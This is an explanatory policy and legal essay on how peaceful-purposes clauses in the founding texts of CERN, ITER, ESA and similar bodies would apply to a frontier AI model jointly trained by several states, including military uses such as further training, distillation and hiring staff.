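# Peaceful-purposes clauses and military use of a jointly developed AI model

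## A jointly developed AI model and the question of military use

Suppose ten states sign a treaty, pool their money, computers and researchers, and train a large AI model. Civil servants in all ten countries use it to draft and translate documents, and hospitals use it to read scans. Then one member's defence ministry asks for access. It wants to search its own networks for security holes and summarise intercepted radio traffic, and later to try the model on operational planning. A second member was about to make the same request. A third is a neutral country whose parliament approved the money for science and health.

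In this section, "the joint lab" is the organisation that the ten states founded, and "the shared model" is the model they paid for. The answer to the ministry depends first on the lab's founding text, the treaty or agreement that creates the lab and sets its purpose. The founding texts of several international research bodies contain a peaceful-purposes clause, which limits the organisation, or the use of its results, to peaceful or non-military ends. Diplomats wrote the best-known of these clauses for particle accelerators, rockets and fusion reactors, and how well the wording fits an AI model depends on a few technical facts.

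### What the ten states own

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best that anyone can currently build, which is roughly the definition used in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). This memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists argues that middle-sized countries should build one together. It projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers for it will cost several times more. Training is paid for once, while the cost of running the model rises with every user. Ten states can therefore sensibly split the training cost and each pay its own running costs.

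The partners are paying for something that is physically a file. The model is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its guess with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After months of training on tens of thousands of chips, the weights encode much of what can be learned from the text. Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”* calls weights "just a list of numbers", and a list of a trillion numbers fits on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

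Altering the model costs little compared with making it. Someone with the weights can continue the training with a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand labelled satellite photographs or a ministry's own intelligence reports. This changes the weights slightly and makes the model better at that task. The same procedure can remove behaviours that the lab trained in on purpose, such as refusing to help with weapons. A user can also leave the original weights untouched, collect the model's answers to a large number of questions, and train a second, usually smaller model to imitate them, which engineers call distillation. Both methods produce a derived model.

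Under hosted access, the weights stay on the joint lab's computers, and users send requests and receive answers over a network. The lab can keep records, refuse certain requests and close accounts. It can do none of this to someone running a copy of the model offline, and it cannot recall the copy.

A defence ministry still has good reasons to want its own copy of the model. With hosted access, the lab's staff, who come from ten countries, could see the ministry's queries, and the service would stop if the cable failed or political goodwill ran out. Hosted access also does not prevent derived models, since a patient user can collect the model's answers and train another model on them unless the lab notices. Brundage suggests a middle option, in which the lab places weaker versions of the model in secured data centres around the world.

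### Dual-use from the first day

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. For many dual-use goods, the military application begins at an identifiable step, such as mounting a lens on a gunsight or enriching uranium well beyond what a power station needs. A treaty can set its limit at that step.

A general-purpose model can be put to military use without a separate step to adapt it. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that such models now do work that used to need custom-built systems, with no special retraining. Its examples include catching software bugs and translating languages. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that the hospital can fix them will find the same flaws for someone who wants to break in. The difference lies in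 who is asking and what they do with the results. Similarly, a model uses the same skill to translate a patent or an intercepted phone call. The blueprint acknowledges this problem in the research of its proposed lab, where advances in AI cybersecurity "could be repurposed for offensive capabilities".

The joint lab cannot comply with a peaceful-purposes clause by leaving military capabilities out of the model. It can train the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it cannot do the same for translation, logistics, planning and code, which make up most of what both armies and other users would want from it.

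Writers on AI safety often use "dual-use" more narrowly. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), the Centre's first report on the subject, uses "dual-use capabilities" to mean the ability to worsen chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and treats this as something a future generation of models may have. By that definition a model could remain safely civilian for years, but by the older and broader one, which is the one that matters for a founding text, the shared model is dual-use as soon as training ends.

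### CERN, ESA and ITER

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954, when European governments pooled money for fundamental research on a scale none of them could afford alone. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council. Chatham House, the London policy institute, counted 23 members before Estonia and Slovenia joined.

The European Space Agency (ESA) dates from 1975, when ten states signed its convention, and now has 23 members. Its members jointly fund the satellites, launchers and scientific missions it develops.

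ITER is the youngest of the three and has the widest membership. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its agreement in 2006, and they are building an experimental reactor in southern France to show that nuclear fusion can be a source of energy.

All three founding texts limit military work, in different words. However, none of the three organisations makes a product that a member can copy overnight and use in every ministry.

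### Military use in the proposals for a joint lab

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different projects. Some of the supporters Chatham House describes want only a safety research institute, which would not need to build its own models. Others want a full joint lab and have had to take some position on militaries, even if only by leaving them out.

Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, proposes the project closest to the original CERN. He would combine the efforts of many companies and countries in one project that develops AI "for global and civilian uses". The project would first secure its chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, then scale up, and finally distribute the benefits, largely through remote access and weaker distilled models. He is not sure about military use, which he calls one of the hardest parts of the plan.

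Brundage suggests that governments could negotiate arms-control agreements on less advanced AI alongside the project. Armies could then keep some AI under agreed rules, and the project's technology could help to detect violations. Alternatively, he suggests, the project could drop the civilian limit and allow defensive military work, perhaps sharing the results worldwide so that no attacker gained an advantage. This second option needs a workable line between defence and offence. Brundage does not try to draw one, and the bug-finding example makes that seem hard to do.

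The first of the Centre for Future Generations' reports uses CERN's name but goes much further into defence work than CERN would. Juijn and colleagues propose a European lab with two security tiers. Most research would sit in the open lower tier. The upper tier would hold the most dangerous models and "certain defensive technology programs", such as automated cybersecurity, flagging disinformation, and intelligence gathering. They present the lab as a contribution to European security and cite DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an example to learn from. Governments that want upper-tier results would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, and countries that join later might also have to meet tests on the rule of law and freedoms. A well-run democracy with a large army would easily meet these conditions, because they concern a government's ability to keep secrets and its treatment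 of citizens.

The Centre's second report, the 2025 blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, describes the institution in more detail, but its chapters on governance, membership and model access contain no rule on military use by members. It does propose decision procedures and access controls that could support such a rule. A board of national representatives would approve major decisions by a weighted supermajority, with votes partly in proportion to money paid in. Access to the most advanced models would tighten in three stages as the models became more dangerous: the lab would first publish weights openly, later license them to qualified firms, and finally keep them and offer only hosted access. The stages depend more on what the model can do than on who the user is, and the published scheme has no test that would exclude a defence contractor based in a trusted member country. In the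 first stage, any army in the world could download the weights.

The same difficulty affects the "Airbus for AI" that a Taipei Times article (2025) proposed, a public-private lab that would train a family of base models and make them freely available to all. The name refers to the aircraft maker that European governments built up in the 1970s. The licence could still ban military use, but the lab could not enforce the ban by controlling who gets the models.

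Abecassis and colleagues are the most openly in favour. They write that a partnership would "strengthen [its members'] military capabilities" even without overtaking the leaders, and they list this alongside economic productivity and reduced dependence on foreign systems. They also complain that existing models are unreliable for defence because the supplier can forbid that use, citing the licence on Meta's Llama models, which they say prohibits most military applications. Members of a joint lab would create the same problem for themselves if they adopted a strict peaceful-purposes clause. The memo does not discuss such a clause and leaves the founders to choose between licensing the model, hosting it centrally and releasing it.

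The research organisation Forethought uses a different precedent, Intelsat, the international body that governments founded to own and run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues for this choice on the grounds that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all human work) will serve mainly commercial purposes and only secondarily military or scientific ones. A later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a plain-English draft treaty for a project that would aim to benefit all humanity "while preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology". Countries outside the project that follow its rules would receive a promise that nobody will use its AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft has no clause on what members' own armed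 forces may do with the model.

That omission matters because of the voting rules. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone, but decisions on deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds. The United States would therefore need votes from its allies to approve a Pentagon request if it counted as a deployment decision, whereas it could approve the request alone if it counted as routine.

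No joint lab is training a frontier model yet, but governments have begun to set one up. In early December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab in Paris. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will be a public-private venture with more than 1 billion euros of initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit that combines public computing time with 800 million euros of private commitments over five years. The funding is a small fraction of the 30 to 35 billion euros over three years that the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary. Private backers supply much of the money, and a peaceful-purposes clause addressed to member states would not by itself bind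 those backers.

### Three rules the founders could choose

Founders who want to settle the ministry's request in advance have three main candidates.

- **A ban.** No member may use the shared model for military or intelligence purposes.
- **Unanimous approval.** A military or intelligence use may go ahead only if no member state objects.
- **National discretion.** Each member state judges for itself whether its own use is allowed.

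Petropoulos and colleagues would start with the states of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada, as founding members. These include Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which are militarily neutral, and France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons. The neutral states have an interest in a ban on military use, as do researchers who would leave rather than work for an army. A ban also makes it easier to admit countries that distrust one another. France and Britain would lean towards letting each member decide for itself, as would any member that joined mainly to stop depending on American or Chinese suppliers for its defence.

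Unanimous approval suits a small state that does not object to every military use but wants a say over its neighbours' uses. It also suits a member with a strong national AI programme, which loses little when a vote fails. Brundage worries that a country with a secret project of its own could abuse its vote to slow the joint one down.

How much a member would give up under a ban on military use depends on what other AI its armed forces can get. If a European lab turned away a defense ministry, the ministry could still buy from American, Chinese or French companies. Forethought's design removes that option, because members agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Under that treaty, a ban on military use would come close to a ban on new frontier AI for every member's armed forces, and the United States seems unlikely to sign it.

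## Whom and what the CERN and ITER clauses bind

The defence ministry's lawyers would want to know whether the peaceful-purposes clause binds their government, and whether it still applies after the ministry alters its copy of the model. The CERN and ITER texts differ on both points. CERN's clause governs what the laboratory does, while ITER's also binds the member states and still applies when their own institutes use the project's technology.

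### CERN's rule covers the laboratory

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides that "the Organization shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN to publish its experimental and theoretical findings or make them "generally available" in some other way. These obligations apply to CERN itself. Nothing in the article limits what a member state may do in its own laboratories or with CERN's findings.

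*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on the CERN rule by the physicist John Ellis. He notes that the French text has CERN abstain "de toute activité à fins militaires" (from any activity for military purposes), which he finds perhaps clearer than the English. The two wordings could give different answers in a borderline case. Suppose a navy asks a laboratory to improve its model's transcription of noisy underwater recordings, and the laboratory's own whale researchers want the same improvement. The English test is whether the work is for military requirements, and the navy's request makes it awkward to say that it isn't. Under the French text, what matters is the purpose of the laboratory's activity, which is whale research. Neither wording makes it a breach if an army later finds the work useful.

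CERN's founders could accept that because of the subject they had chosen. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) explains that governments were ready to spend money on atomic energy, but that it brought secrecy and separate national programmes with it. High-energy particle physics lay outside the taboos on uranium fission, yet was close enough for joint successes to have "a beneficial influence on the national pursuits". Some of those pursuits were military, since Britain had tested its first atomic bomb nine months before the Convention opened for signature. The Convention allows for such work by requiring members to help the exchange of scientific information without obliging any member to share what it believes would harm its security.

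Kowarski's report also carries a legal notice in which CERN claimed no property rights in any patentable invention the report might describe and offered it "for the free use of research institutions, manufacturers and others". CERN kept only the right to oppose anyone else who tried to patent the invention. The notice sets no condition about peaceful use, so its offer extends to artillery manufacturers.

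### How CERN applies the rule

CERN applies the clause in large part through its choice of partners. Ellis and a CERN Director-General once travelled abroad to discuss collaboration with a research group, but the meeting ended early when the hosts disclosed that they worked on military laser systems. Another institute approached CERN, which ended the discussion after its checks showed that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. CERN works with institutes that do both civilian and military research if a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the rest, and then only with the people on the civilian side.

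Ellis gives no names or dates, and tells these stories to persuade DESY, a German physics centre that has debated allowing military research, to stay civilian. They are good evidence of how CERN's scientists understand the rule, but weak evidence of how consistently CERN enforces it. The fence would be of limited use to a joint lab because, although it keeps people and equipment apart, a civilian group that had received the shared weights could pass them to its military neighbours on a portable drive.

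CERN's facilities draw about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries. Most come from institutes in member states. Countries outside CERN sign cooperation agreements in which they promise to use the results only for non-military purposes. Article II requires no such explicit promise about results from the founders, although the memoranda for individual experiments, which institutes from member states also join, contain similar wording. CERN counts the outside researchers as members of its personnel and expects them to respect its peaceful mission. Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether all of them do.

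The rule has been hardest to apply to a large partner with powerful supporters. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, has 16 member countries, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. The Russian government supplies most of its money. JINR has its own peaceful-purposes clause, under which its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's management suspended exchanges of money, materials and staff with the institute. The Council commended this and ruled out new collaborations with JINR until further notice. In CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council quoted Article II and announced a review of the agreement with JINR, which would renew automatically for five years in January 2025 unless one side gave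 notice.

In June 2024, the CERN Council fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to end the agreement with JINR. Ukraine's delegate, Borys Grynyov, argued that some of the research in Dubna had military applications, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion. A CERN spokesperson responded in general terms that CERN and its collaborations do only peaceful research, and that relations with JINR were by then symbolic. Article II doesn't specify how much military work disqualifies a partner, so the question went to a vote in which members also considered other things, including the war and the value of keeping a scientific channel open.

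CERN has since written general principles for the use of AI, under which any such use at CERN "must be for non-military purposes only". The principles apply to the organisation, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities. Like the Convention's restriction, this one attaches to the laboratory's people and machines. A visiting physicist who takes a trained network home and runs it there is no longer bound by these principles, though the physicist's institute may have made other promises.

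### ITER's Article 20 covers the members

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), or ITER Agreement, has a six-paragraph article on the subject, headed "Peaceful uses and non-proliferation".

The main duty is in paragraph 1, which requires the ITER Organization and its members to use "solely for peaceful purposes" any material, equipment or technology that they generate or receive under the treaty. The restriction depends on where the item came from, so a member may use a magnet design from the project in a power station but not in a weapon, even if its own engineers do all the work on its own soil. Members remain free to use "for their own purposes" whatever they acquired or developed independently of the treaty.

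Paragraph 2 bars anyone from transferring the project's material, equipment or technology to a third party for use in making nuclear weapons "or for any non-peaceful purposes". The ban depends on the purpose of the transfer, so it permits a sale to a foreign hospital. It does not require the buyer to sign anything, which leaves a gap if the hospital later resells the equipment.

Under paragraph 3, the ITER Organization and the members must take appropriate measures to carry out the article "in an efficient and transparent manner". The ITER Council, where all the members sit, must also establish a policy. The treaty's voting rules require unanimity for that policy, so any one of the seven members can block a strict version.

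Paragraph 4 requires the parties to consult each other on any issue that arises in applying the article. Under paragraph 5, no member has to transfer anything contrary to its national export control laws, under which a government licenses or forbids the sale of sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. Paragraph 6 preserves the parties' rights and obligations under other treaties on nuclear non-proliferation.

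Article 20 does not define "peaceful", although lawyers and governments have long disagreed on whether the word excludes all military activity or only aggression. The article does not provide for inspectors. If members disagree about its meaning, they must consult and may ask for mediation, but they can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

When the experiments end, ITER will hand its facilities to France for dismantling, and the treaty keeps France bound by Article 20 afterwards. CERN's military clause has no equivalent provision, and since it binds only the organisation, it would presumably lapse if the organisation were dissolved. This difference would matter a good deal to a joint lab, because its model weights could easily remain on a member's servers after the lab closed.

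### Why states with nuclear weapons could sign

China, India, Russia and the United States signed the ITER Agreement themselves in 2006, and France and Britain joined through Euratom, the European atomic energy community. All six had nuclear weapons at the time. The agreement's terms explain much of why they were willing to join.

The exception for independent technology is probably the most important. Five of the six had tested hydrogen bombs decades before, and their weapons laboratories could keep working without a civilian reactor project. Under Article 20 they had to keep ITER's technology out of those laboratories, but they could go on using what was already there. Paragraph 6 reassured India in particular, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and took on none of that treaty's duties by joining ITER. The export control paragraph let each government keep its own sensitive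 components at home. Because the Council needed unanimity, no majority could later turn a general promise into an intrusive inspection scheme.

The same bargain would work differently for an AI model, because a joint lab's members would probably not have a better model at home. An ITER-type clause would leave members free to use independent technology, but if a country joined because it could not afford to train its own model, any independent model it could use would probably be worse than the shared one. The clause would restrict a member with a strong AI industry much less, since it could give its army a national model and keep the shared one for its hospitals.

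The exception also requires members to keep two stocks of technology apart. A weapons laboratory can do this with marked documents and locked rooms, but an AI developer mixes training data, code and model outputs from many sources and may be unable to separate them a few years later.

### The Council's policy and the agreement with Canada

The ITER Council assigned the work under Article 20 to a group on export control, peaceful uses and non-proliferation. In April 2009 the group finished reviewing two draft policies for the Council, one on export control and one on peaceful uses and non-proliferation, according to the ITER Organization's *Export Control Group meets in Washington* (2009). It next met that October, when it had some twenty members from governments, export control authorities and the agencies that supply ITER's parts. ITER's legal adviser, Harry Tuinder, said such meetings "are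 all about coordination", according to the ITER Organization's *Anything to declare?* The ITER Organization also reported that delegates at the fifth meeting discussed a process for carrying out the Council's policy on peaceful uses.

Much of the visible work concerned export control. The organisation compared the reactor's parts with national control lists so that customs officers would not stop a component on its way to France. Maas, writing in a personal capacity in *Export Control* (2013), reported that by December 2013 ITER had received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions and had issued 20 end-user certificates, in which the recipient of a sensitive item declares what it will use the item for. Maas wrote that the group "will not interfere with due process in the Member". In the United States, companies and universities that work on ITER are themselves responsible for obeying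 American export law, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory reminded them in *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012).

These measures mostly govern what goes into ITER. Maas and the ITER newsletters describe no check on what a member does with technology it takes out. One reason is that the reactor is still under construction, so there has been little to take. According to the newsletter, ITER might develop materials and technologies that need control during its twenty years of operation, and the group would be the place to discuss them. A joint lab would not have this long grace period, because it could have a model worth misusing after its first training run.

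Unlike CERN, ITER also does not screen its partners, and its treaty accepts governments with armed forces as members. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia was still taking part in September 2026 despite EU sanctions. This is legally possible because the clause restricts what members do with ITER's technology, and Russia's war does not in itself breach that restriction.

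The treaty binds only its parties, so ITER needs separate contracts to extend the rule to others. The clearest example is its agreement with Canada, which is not an ITER member. The two sides signed it in October 2020, and it came into force in May 2021 (Government of Canada, 2021). It covers the supply of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that fuels fusion reactors and boosts the power of nuclear warheads, as well as the equipment and technology for handling it.

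The agreement between ITER and Canada specifies much of what Article 20 leaves general. Cooperation is "exclusively for peaceful purposes". ITER may use what Canada supplies only for fusion and only in its own facilities, unless Canada agrees in writing to some other peaceful use. The wording does not allow Canada to consent to a military use. Either side needs the other's written consent before passing anything to a third party, except that Canada gave a general authorisation, which approves a whole category in advance, for technology that French regulators require for their work. Each side sends the other an annual inventory of everything the agreement covers. Canada has the same duties for any covered technology it receives from ITER, so it must use that technology peacefully even though it never signed the ITER Agreement.

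Two of the agreement's definitions would be useful to the founders of a joint lab. One excludes "data available to the public" from protected technology. The other covers equipment and technology "derived" from the supplied items or obtained "by the use of" them, a category that Article 20 does not mention.

### Four things a member might do with the shared model

Suppose the ten founders of the joint lab copied either clause into their own treaty, replacing only "physics" or "fusion" with "AI". One member's defence ministry then further trains the shared weights so that the model picks out targets for air strikes, trains a smaller model on the shared model's outputs, applies the training method from the lab's published paper to a model of its own, and hires several of the lab's engineers. The table shows how each clause, going by its text alone, would apply to these four acts.

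| The ministry's act | CERN's wording | ITER's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further trains the shared weights for target selection | Outside the clause, unless the lab helps | A breach, if target selection is not "peaceful" |
| Trains a smaller model on the outputs | Outside the clause, unless the lab knowingly supplies the outputs for this | A breach if the aim is military from the start; unclear if the army adopts the model later |
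| Reuses the published training method | Allowed | A breach on paper for members; outsiders are free to do it |
| Hires the lab's staff | Outside the clause | Outside the clause, unless they bring code or documents |

**Further training.** CERN's wording would let the ministry train the model further on its own computers, because the clause binds only the lab. The lab would break its own rule if its engineers helped. Going by the laser and missile cases, it would probably also refuse to send the weights to a defence ministry. It wouldn't have that reason to refuse the science ministry, which could then pass them on.

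Hosted access changes this result. If the weights never leave the lab's computers, the lab itself runs the training and produces every answer, so answering a request to pick targets is work the lab does for a military purpose. A clause that binds only the lab can therefore restrain members, as long as the lab can tell who is asking and why. It does almost nothing to restrain anyone to whom the lab gives a copy of the weights.

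ITER's wording applies directly to the ministry. The weights are technology that the member received under the treaty, and training them further is a use of them, even though the images and labels are the ministry's own. The ministry's best defence would be that selecting targets for national defence is a peaceful purpose. It might also argue that a file of numbers is not "technology", which Article 20 does not define. The Canadian agreement defines the term to include software and technical data, and a joint lab could settle that question by naming the weights in its own definition.

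To train another model on the shared model's answers, the ministry must first query the shared model, and under ITER's wording that is already a use. If the ministry does this to build a military system, it breaches the clause when it queries the model.

The case is harder to judge if the member's health ministry trains the small model for hospitals and the army copies it two years later. The hospital model contains none of the shared weights. The member would argue that its own engineers developed it on their own computers, independently of the treaty. The other members would reply that a model trained to imitate the shared model is hardly independent of it. They seem to have the better argument, but Article 20 does not settle the matter.

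The Canadian wording would cover the hospital model, because the member plainly obtained it by using supplied technology. But the wording refers to items derived from technology that one side supplied to the other, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a third model trained on the outputs of the second. It may also cover too much. If programmers at a national laboratory used the shared model to help write their code, every model they trained with that code would be something they obtained "by the use of" the shared model. Within a few years a member might have no AI system that fell clearly outside the clause, which France, for one, would be unlikely to accept. The founders would need to set a limit, for instance by covering models trained on the shared model's outputs but not models whose developers used it only as an assistant.

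ITER's annex on intellectual property, published with the treaty in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), mentions "derivative works" in defining improvements and arranging licences. Article 20 of the treaty, rather than the annex, covers peaceful use.

CERN's clause allows people to reuse the published method, and the duty to publish exists so that they can. An army in any country may read the paper. Under ITER's wording, the method is technology that the project generated, and publication does not release members from their promise. A member that used the method for a weapon would break the treaty, while a non-member that had paid nothing could lawfully do the same. The member would presumably reply that it found the method in the open literature. Canada's exclusion of public data avoids this unequal treatment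 but gives up any control over how others use what the lab publishes.

A rich member with its own chips could quickly put a published method to military use, but a small member that can't afford a large training run would get little from the method without the weights.

Neither clause prevents a military programme from hiring CERN or ITER staff. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government in carrying out their duties, but that rule ends with the job. ITER appoints its staff for terms of up to five years, and members also lend it employees who later go home, so experienced people return to national programmes under the treaty's own rules.

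ITER owns the inventions its staff make, and an engineer who left with a copy of the training code would be taking ITER's technology. But the annex doesn't cover what an engineer only remembers, such as how to rescue a failing training run, because it treats know-how as intellectual property only if it exists "in written or otherwise documented form". The Canadian agreement comes closer to covering such knowledge, since it counts "assistance" as technology, but only if the supplier designated it as sensitive beforehand. The founders of a joint lab could require departing staff to wait a year or two before joining a military project. That would protect the most recent know-how but make the lab a less attractive employer.

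### The duty to publish

For physics, CERN's exclusion of military work and its duty to publish support each other. Ellis points out that the duty to publish hinders work with military institutes, which need secrecy. It also prevents any member from gaining a private advantage from the joint work. Armies can read the papers, but they would have to do much more work to turn a finding about particle collisions into a weapon.

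If the same duty covered weights, the lab would have to publish a finished product. That reading is plausible, because a training run is an experiment in the ordinary sense and the weights are its main result. CERN has also extended its principle of openness to software and hardware, according to Ellis. A founding text that copied Article II unchanged would give any member or outside researcher a fair argument that the lab must release the model.

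Once the lab released the model's weights, hosted access would no longer work as a control, because anyone the lab refused could download them. An army could remove the lab's built-in refusals through further training. An ITER-type promise by the members would still legally bind them, but no one else, and a ban on transfers to third parties would mean little because the lab would already have transferred the model to everyone. The lab could still truthfully report that it did no work for military requirements.

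The founders would therefore have to separate the weights from the results that the lab must publish. ITER's treaty makes a similar separation. It requires ITER to publish its scientific results after a reasonable delay to secure legal protection, and Article 20 governs the use of its technology. CERN has also moved some way from the plain words of its 1953 convention. In its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, it favours open-source release of software and datasets "while protecting critical assets and data". A joint lab could publish its papers and safety tests and keep the weights and the most sensitive training code private.

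CERN has published its results since the 1950s, so its Council does not have to choose which government departments may have them. A joint lab that withheld its model's weights would have to make that choice for every request from a member, including requests from defence ministries.

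## How ESA came to read "exclusively peaceful" as allowing defence work

Neither the ITER Agreement nor ESA's 1975 convention defines "peaceful." For about 25 years the agency kept out of defence work, and as late as 2001 its director general cited the convention as the reason. In 2025, with the convention's wording on this point unchanged, a later director general asked governments to pay for a reconnaissance satellite network meant partly for armed forces.

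### What Article II restricts

Article II of the ESA Convention, in the text ESA publishes, gives the agency the purpose of promoting, "for exclusively peaceful purposes, cooperation among European States in space research and technology". The results are to be used for science and working satellite systems. In the preamble, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, the signatories also state their wish to define "a European space programme for exclusively peaceful purposes".

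The clause works more like CERN's than ITER's, because it limits what governments do together through ESA, not what each does at home. Article III allows members to use the inventions that ESA owns "for their own purposes", free of charge. Article IX entitles a member that helped fund a programme to order the resulting products, again for its own purposes. Neither article requires those purposes to be peaceful. Outside Article II and the preamble, the main text uses the word "peaceful" only once, in a provision on exports. The Council, where each member has one vote, adopts rules for sending ESA technology outside the members' territories, "bearing in mind the peaceful purposes of the Agency".

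Under the earlier reading of Article II, a member's air force could reuse a sensor that ESA had developed for scientists, but ESA needed a new reading before it could develop one for an air force.

### The two readings of "peaceful"

If "peaceful" means non-military, it excludes every military activity, so an agency with a peaceful-purposes clause could not build a communications satellite even for an army that was never deployed. If it means non-aggressive, it excludes only aggression and allows defensive military work.

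Both camps argue from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic treaty on what states may do in space. The first paragraph of Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or station them elsewhere in space. The second requires states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel to take part in scientific research.

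Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use*, points out that Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty uses the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" only in its paragraph on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Satellites orbiting the Earth fall under the other paragraph, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not reconnaissance satellites or, in Gantt's view, defensive lasers.

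Gantt also argues from self-defence. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law, including the United Nations Charter. Article 51 of the Charter preserves each member's "inherent right" to defend itself against armed attack, alone or with allies. Gantt infers a right to keep forces and equipment ready in advance, including in space, because a state can hardly defend itself without preparing. The United States has relied on Article 51 in the same way to argue that "peaceful" means non-aggressive.

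Freeland (2016), in *Peaceful Purposes?*, reports that most space lawyers took the opposite view and read the paragraph on the Moon as directed against military activity itself. Freeland also concedes that governments with space programmes never followed that reading, since their armed forces used satellites almost from the beginning. Scholarly opinion seems to have shifted since. Persoz (2023) finds that recent writers prefer the non-aggressive reading because it fits what states do, but objects that it "empties the principle". The UN Charter already forbids aggression everywhere, so a clause that forbids only aggression adds nothing.

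The non-aggressive reading is also hard to apply in practice, because nearly every government describes its own forces as defensive. Whoever applies the clause has to judge whether a military operation is lawful, which is much harder than judging whether the user is an army.

Neither of Gantt's arguments applies easily to ESA. The argument about orbit depends on the wording of the 1967 treaty, which applies the phrase to the Moon but not to orbit, whereas ESA's founders applied it to everything their agency would do. The right of self-defence belongs to states and doesn't settle what a body they create for a limited purpose may do. European governments had the same right when they barred CERN from military work.

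Comparing ESA with CERN gives a better argument for the non-aggressive reading. The founders modelled ESA on CERN in several respects and could have copied its ban on work "for military requirements". They chose a looser phrase from space law instead, when both superpowers were already using satellites for military purposes. However, the agency's first two decades suggest that most of the founders still expected it to be civilian.

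### Inmarsat and the navies

Inmarsat had to apply almost the same words as ESA. Governments founded it in 1979 to provide satellite communications for ships, above all for distress and safety calls. Its convention required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", and according to Gantt the negotiators gave the phrase considerable attention.

Navies used Inmarsat anyway. Gantt says cautiously that this "could suggest" a non-aggressive reading in practice. A warship's crew calling for help or phoning home is a weak test, since even a strict reader might allow it. IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation*, an online reference page, describes a harder case. It reports that Inmarsat's members and staff concluded that United Nations forces acting under the Security Council could use the system even while engaged in armed conflict. That goes well beyond distress calls,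 but the conclusion relies heavily on the Security Council's authority, so it doesn't follow that a single state could use the system in a war that it called defensive.

In *Recent Developments at Inmarsat*, the organisation's general counsel, Auckenthaler (1995), reported that it was reconsidering its policy on the peaceful-purposes clause. The paper also defends a flexible reading of founding treaties, in a dispute unrelated to military use. Inmarsat wanted to set up a private company for a new satellite phone system, but its convention did not mention a power to do so. In December 1994 the member states considered the question and approved the plan by acclamation.

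Auckenthaler argued that an organisation's founding text resembles a constitution, so the members may adapt its meaning as circumstances change. Inmarsat had 28 member states when its convention took effect and 75 at the time of the vote. Auckenthaler saw no reason why the early members' intentions should prevail over the current members' political will. ESA's lawyers could make the same argument, since ESA has grown from ten signatories to 23 members.

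Other space agreements relied less on the word "peaceful" alone. Intelsat's agreement expressly excluded "military purposes" for one class of services, and the partners in the International Space Station agreed that each would decide whether a use of its own modules was peaceful.

### ESA's first decades

ESA's origins were political as well as scientific. In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *A Conversation with Josef Aschbacher, Director General of the European Space Agency* (2025), Aschbacher recalls that the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if the owners did not use it for commercial or security purposes. European leaders concluded that they needed their own rocket, which became Ariane.

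*Space and Security Policy in Europe* (2003), an ESA-funded study by the Istituto Affari Internazionali and its partners, describes the early agency as "excluded de facto from any military activity". The study adds that France had tacitly wanted Ariane partly for access to military uses of space, such as gathering intelligence from orbit.

Ariane rockets launched the French-led Helios-1 military reconnaissance satellites, and engineers tested Helios-1 at ESTEC, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands. Article IX of the ESA convention is a plausible basis for the tests, because it lets members use the agency's facilities for their own programmes at their own cost. In 1993 an ESA committee recommended that the agency stay open to helping set up a satellite surveillance system for the Western European Union, a defence alliance.

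Lord Kennet, a member of the British House of Lords, repeatedly asked ministers what the clause allowed. Earl Howe replied that the alliance's Satellite Centre could already acquire and use ESA images, "respecting constraints of ESA's convention" (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1997). The customer was a defence organisation, but ESA did not have to design anything for it.
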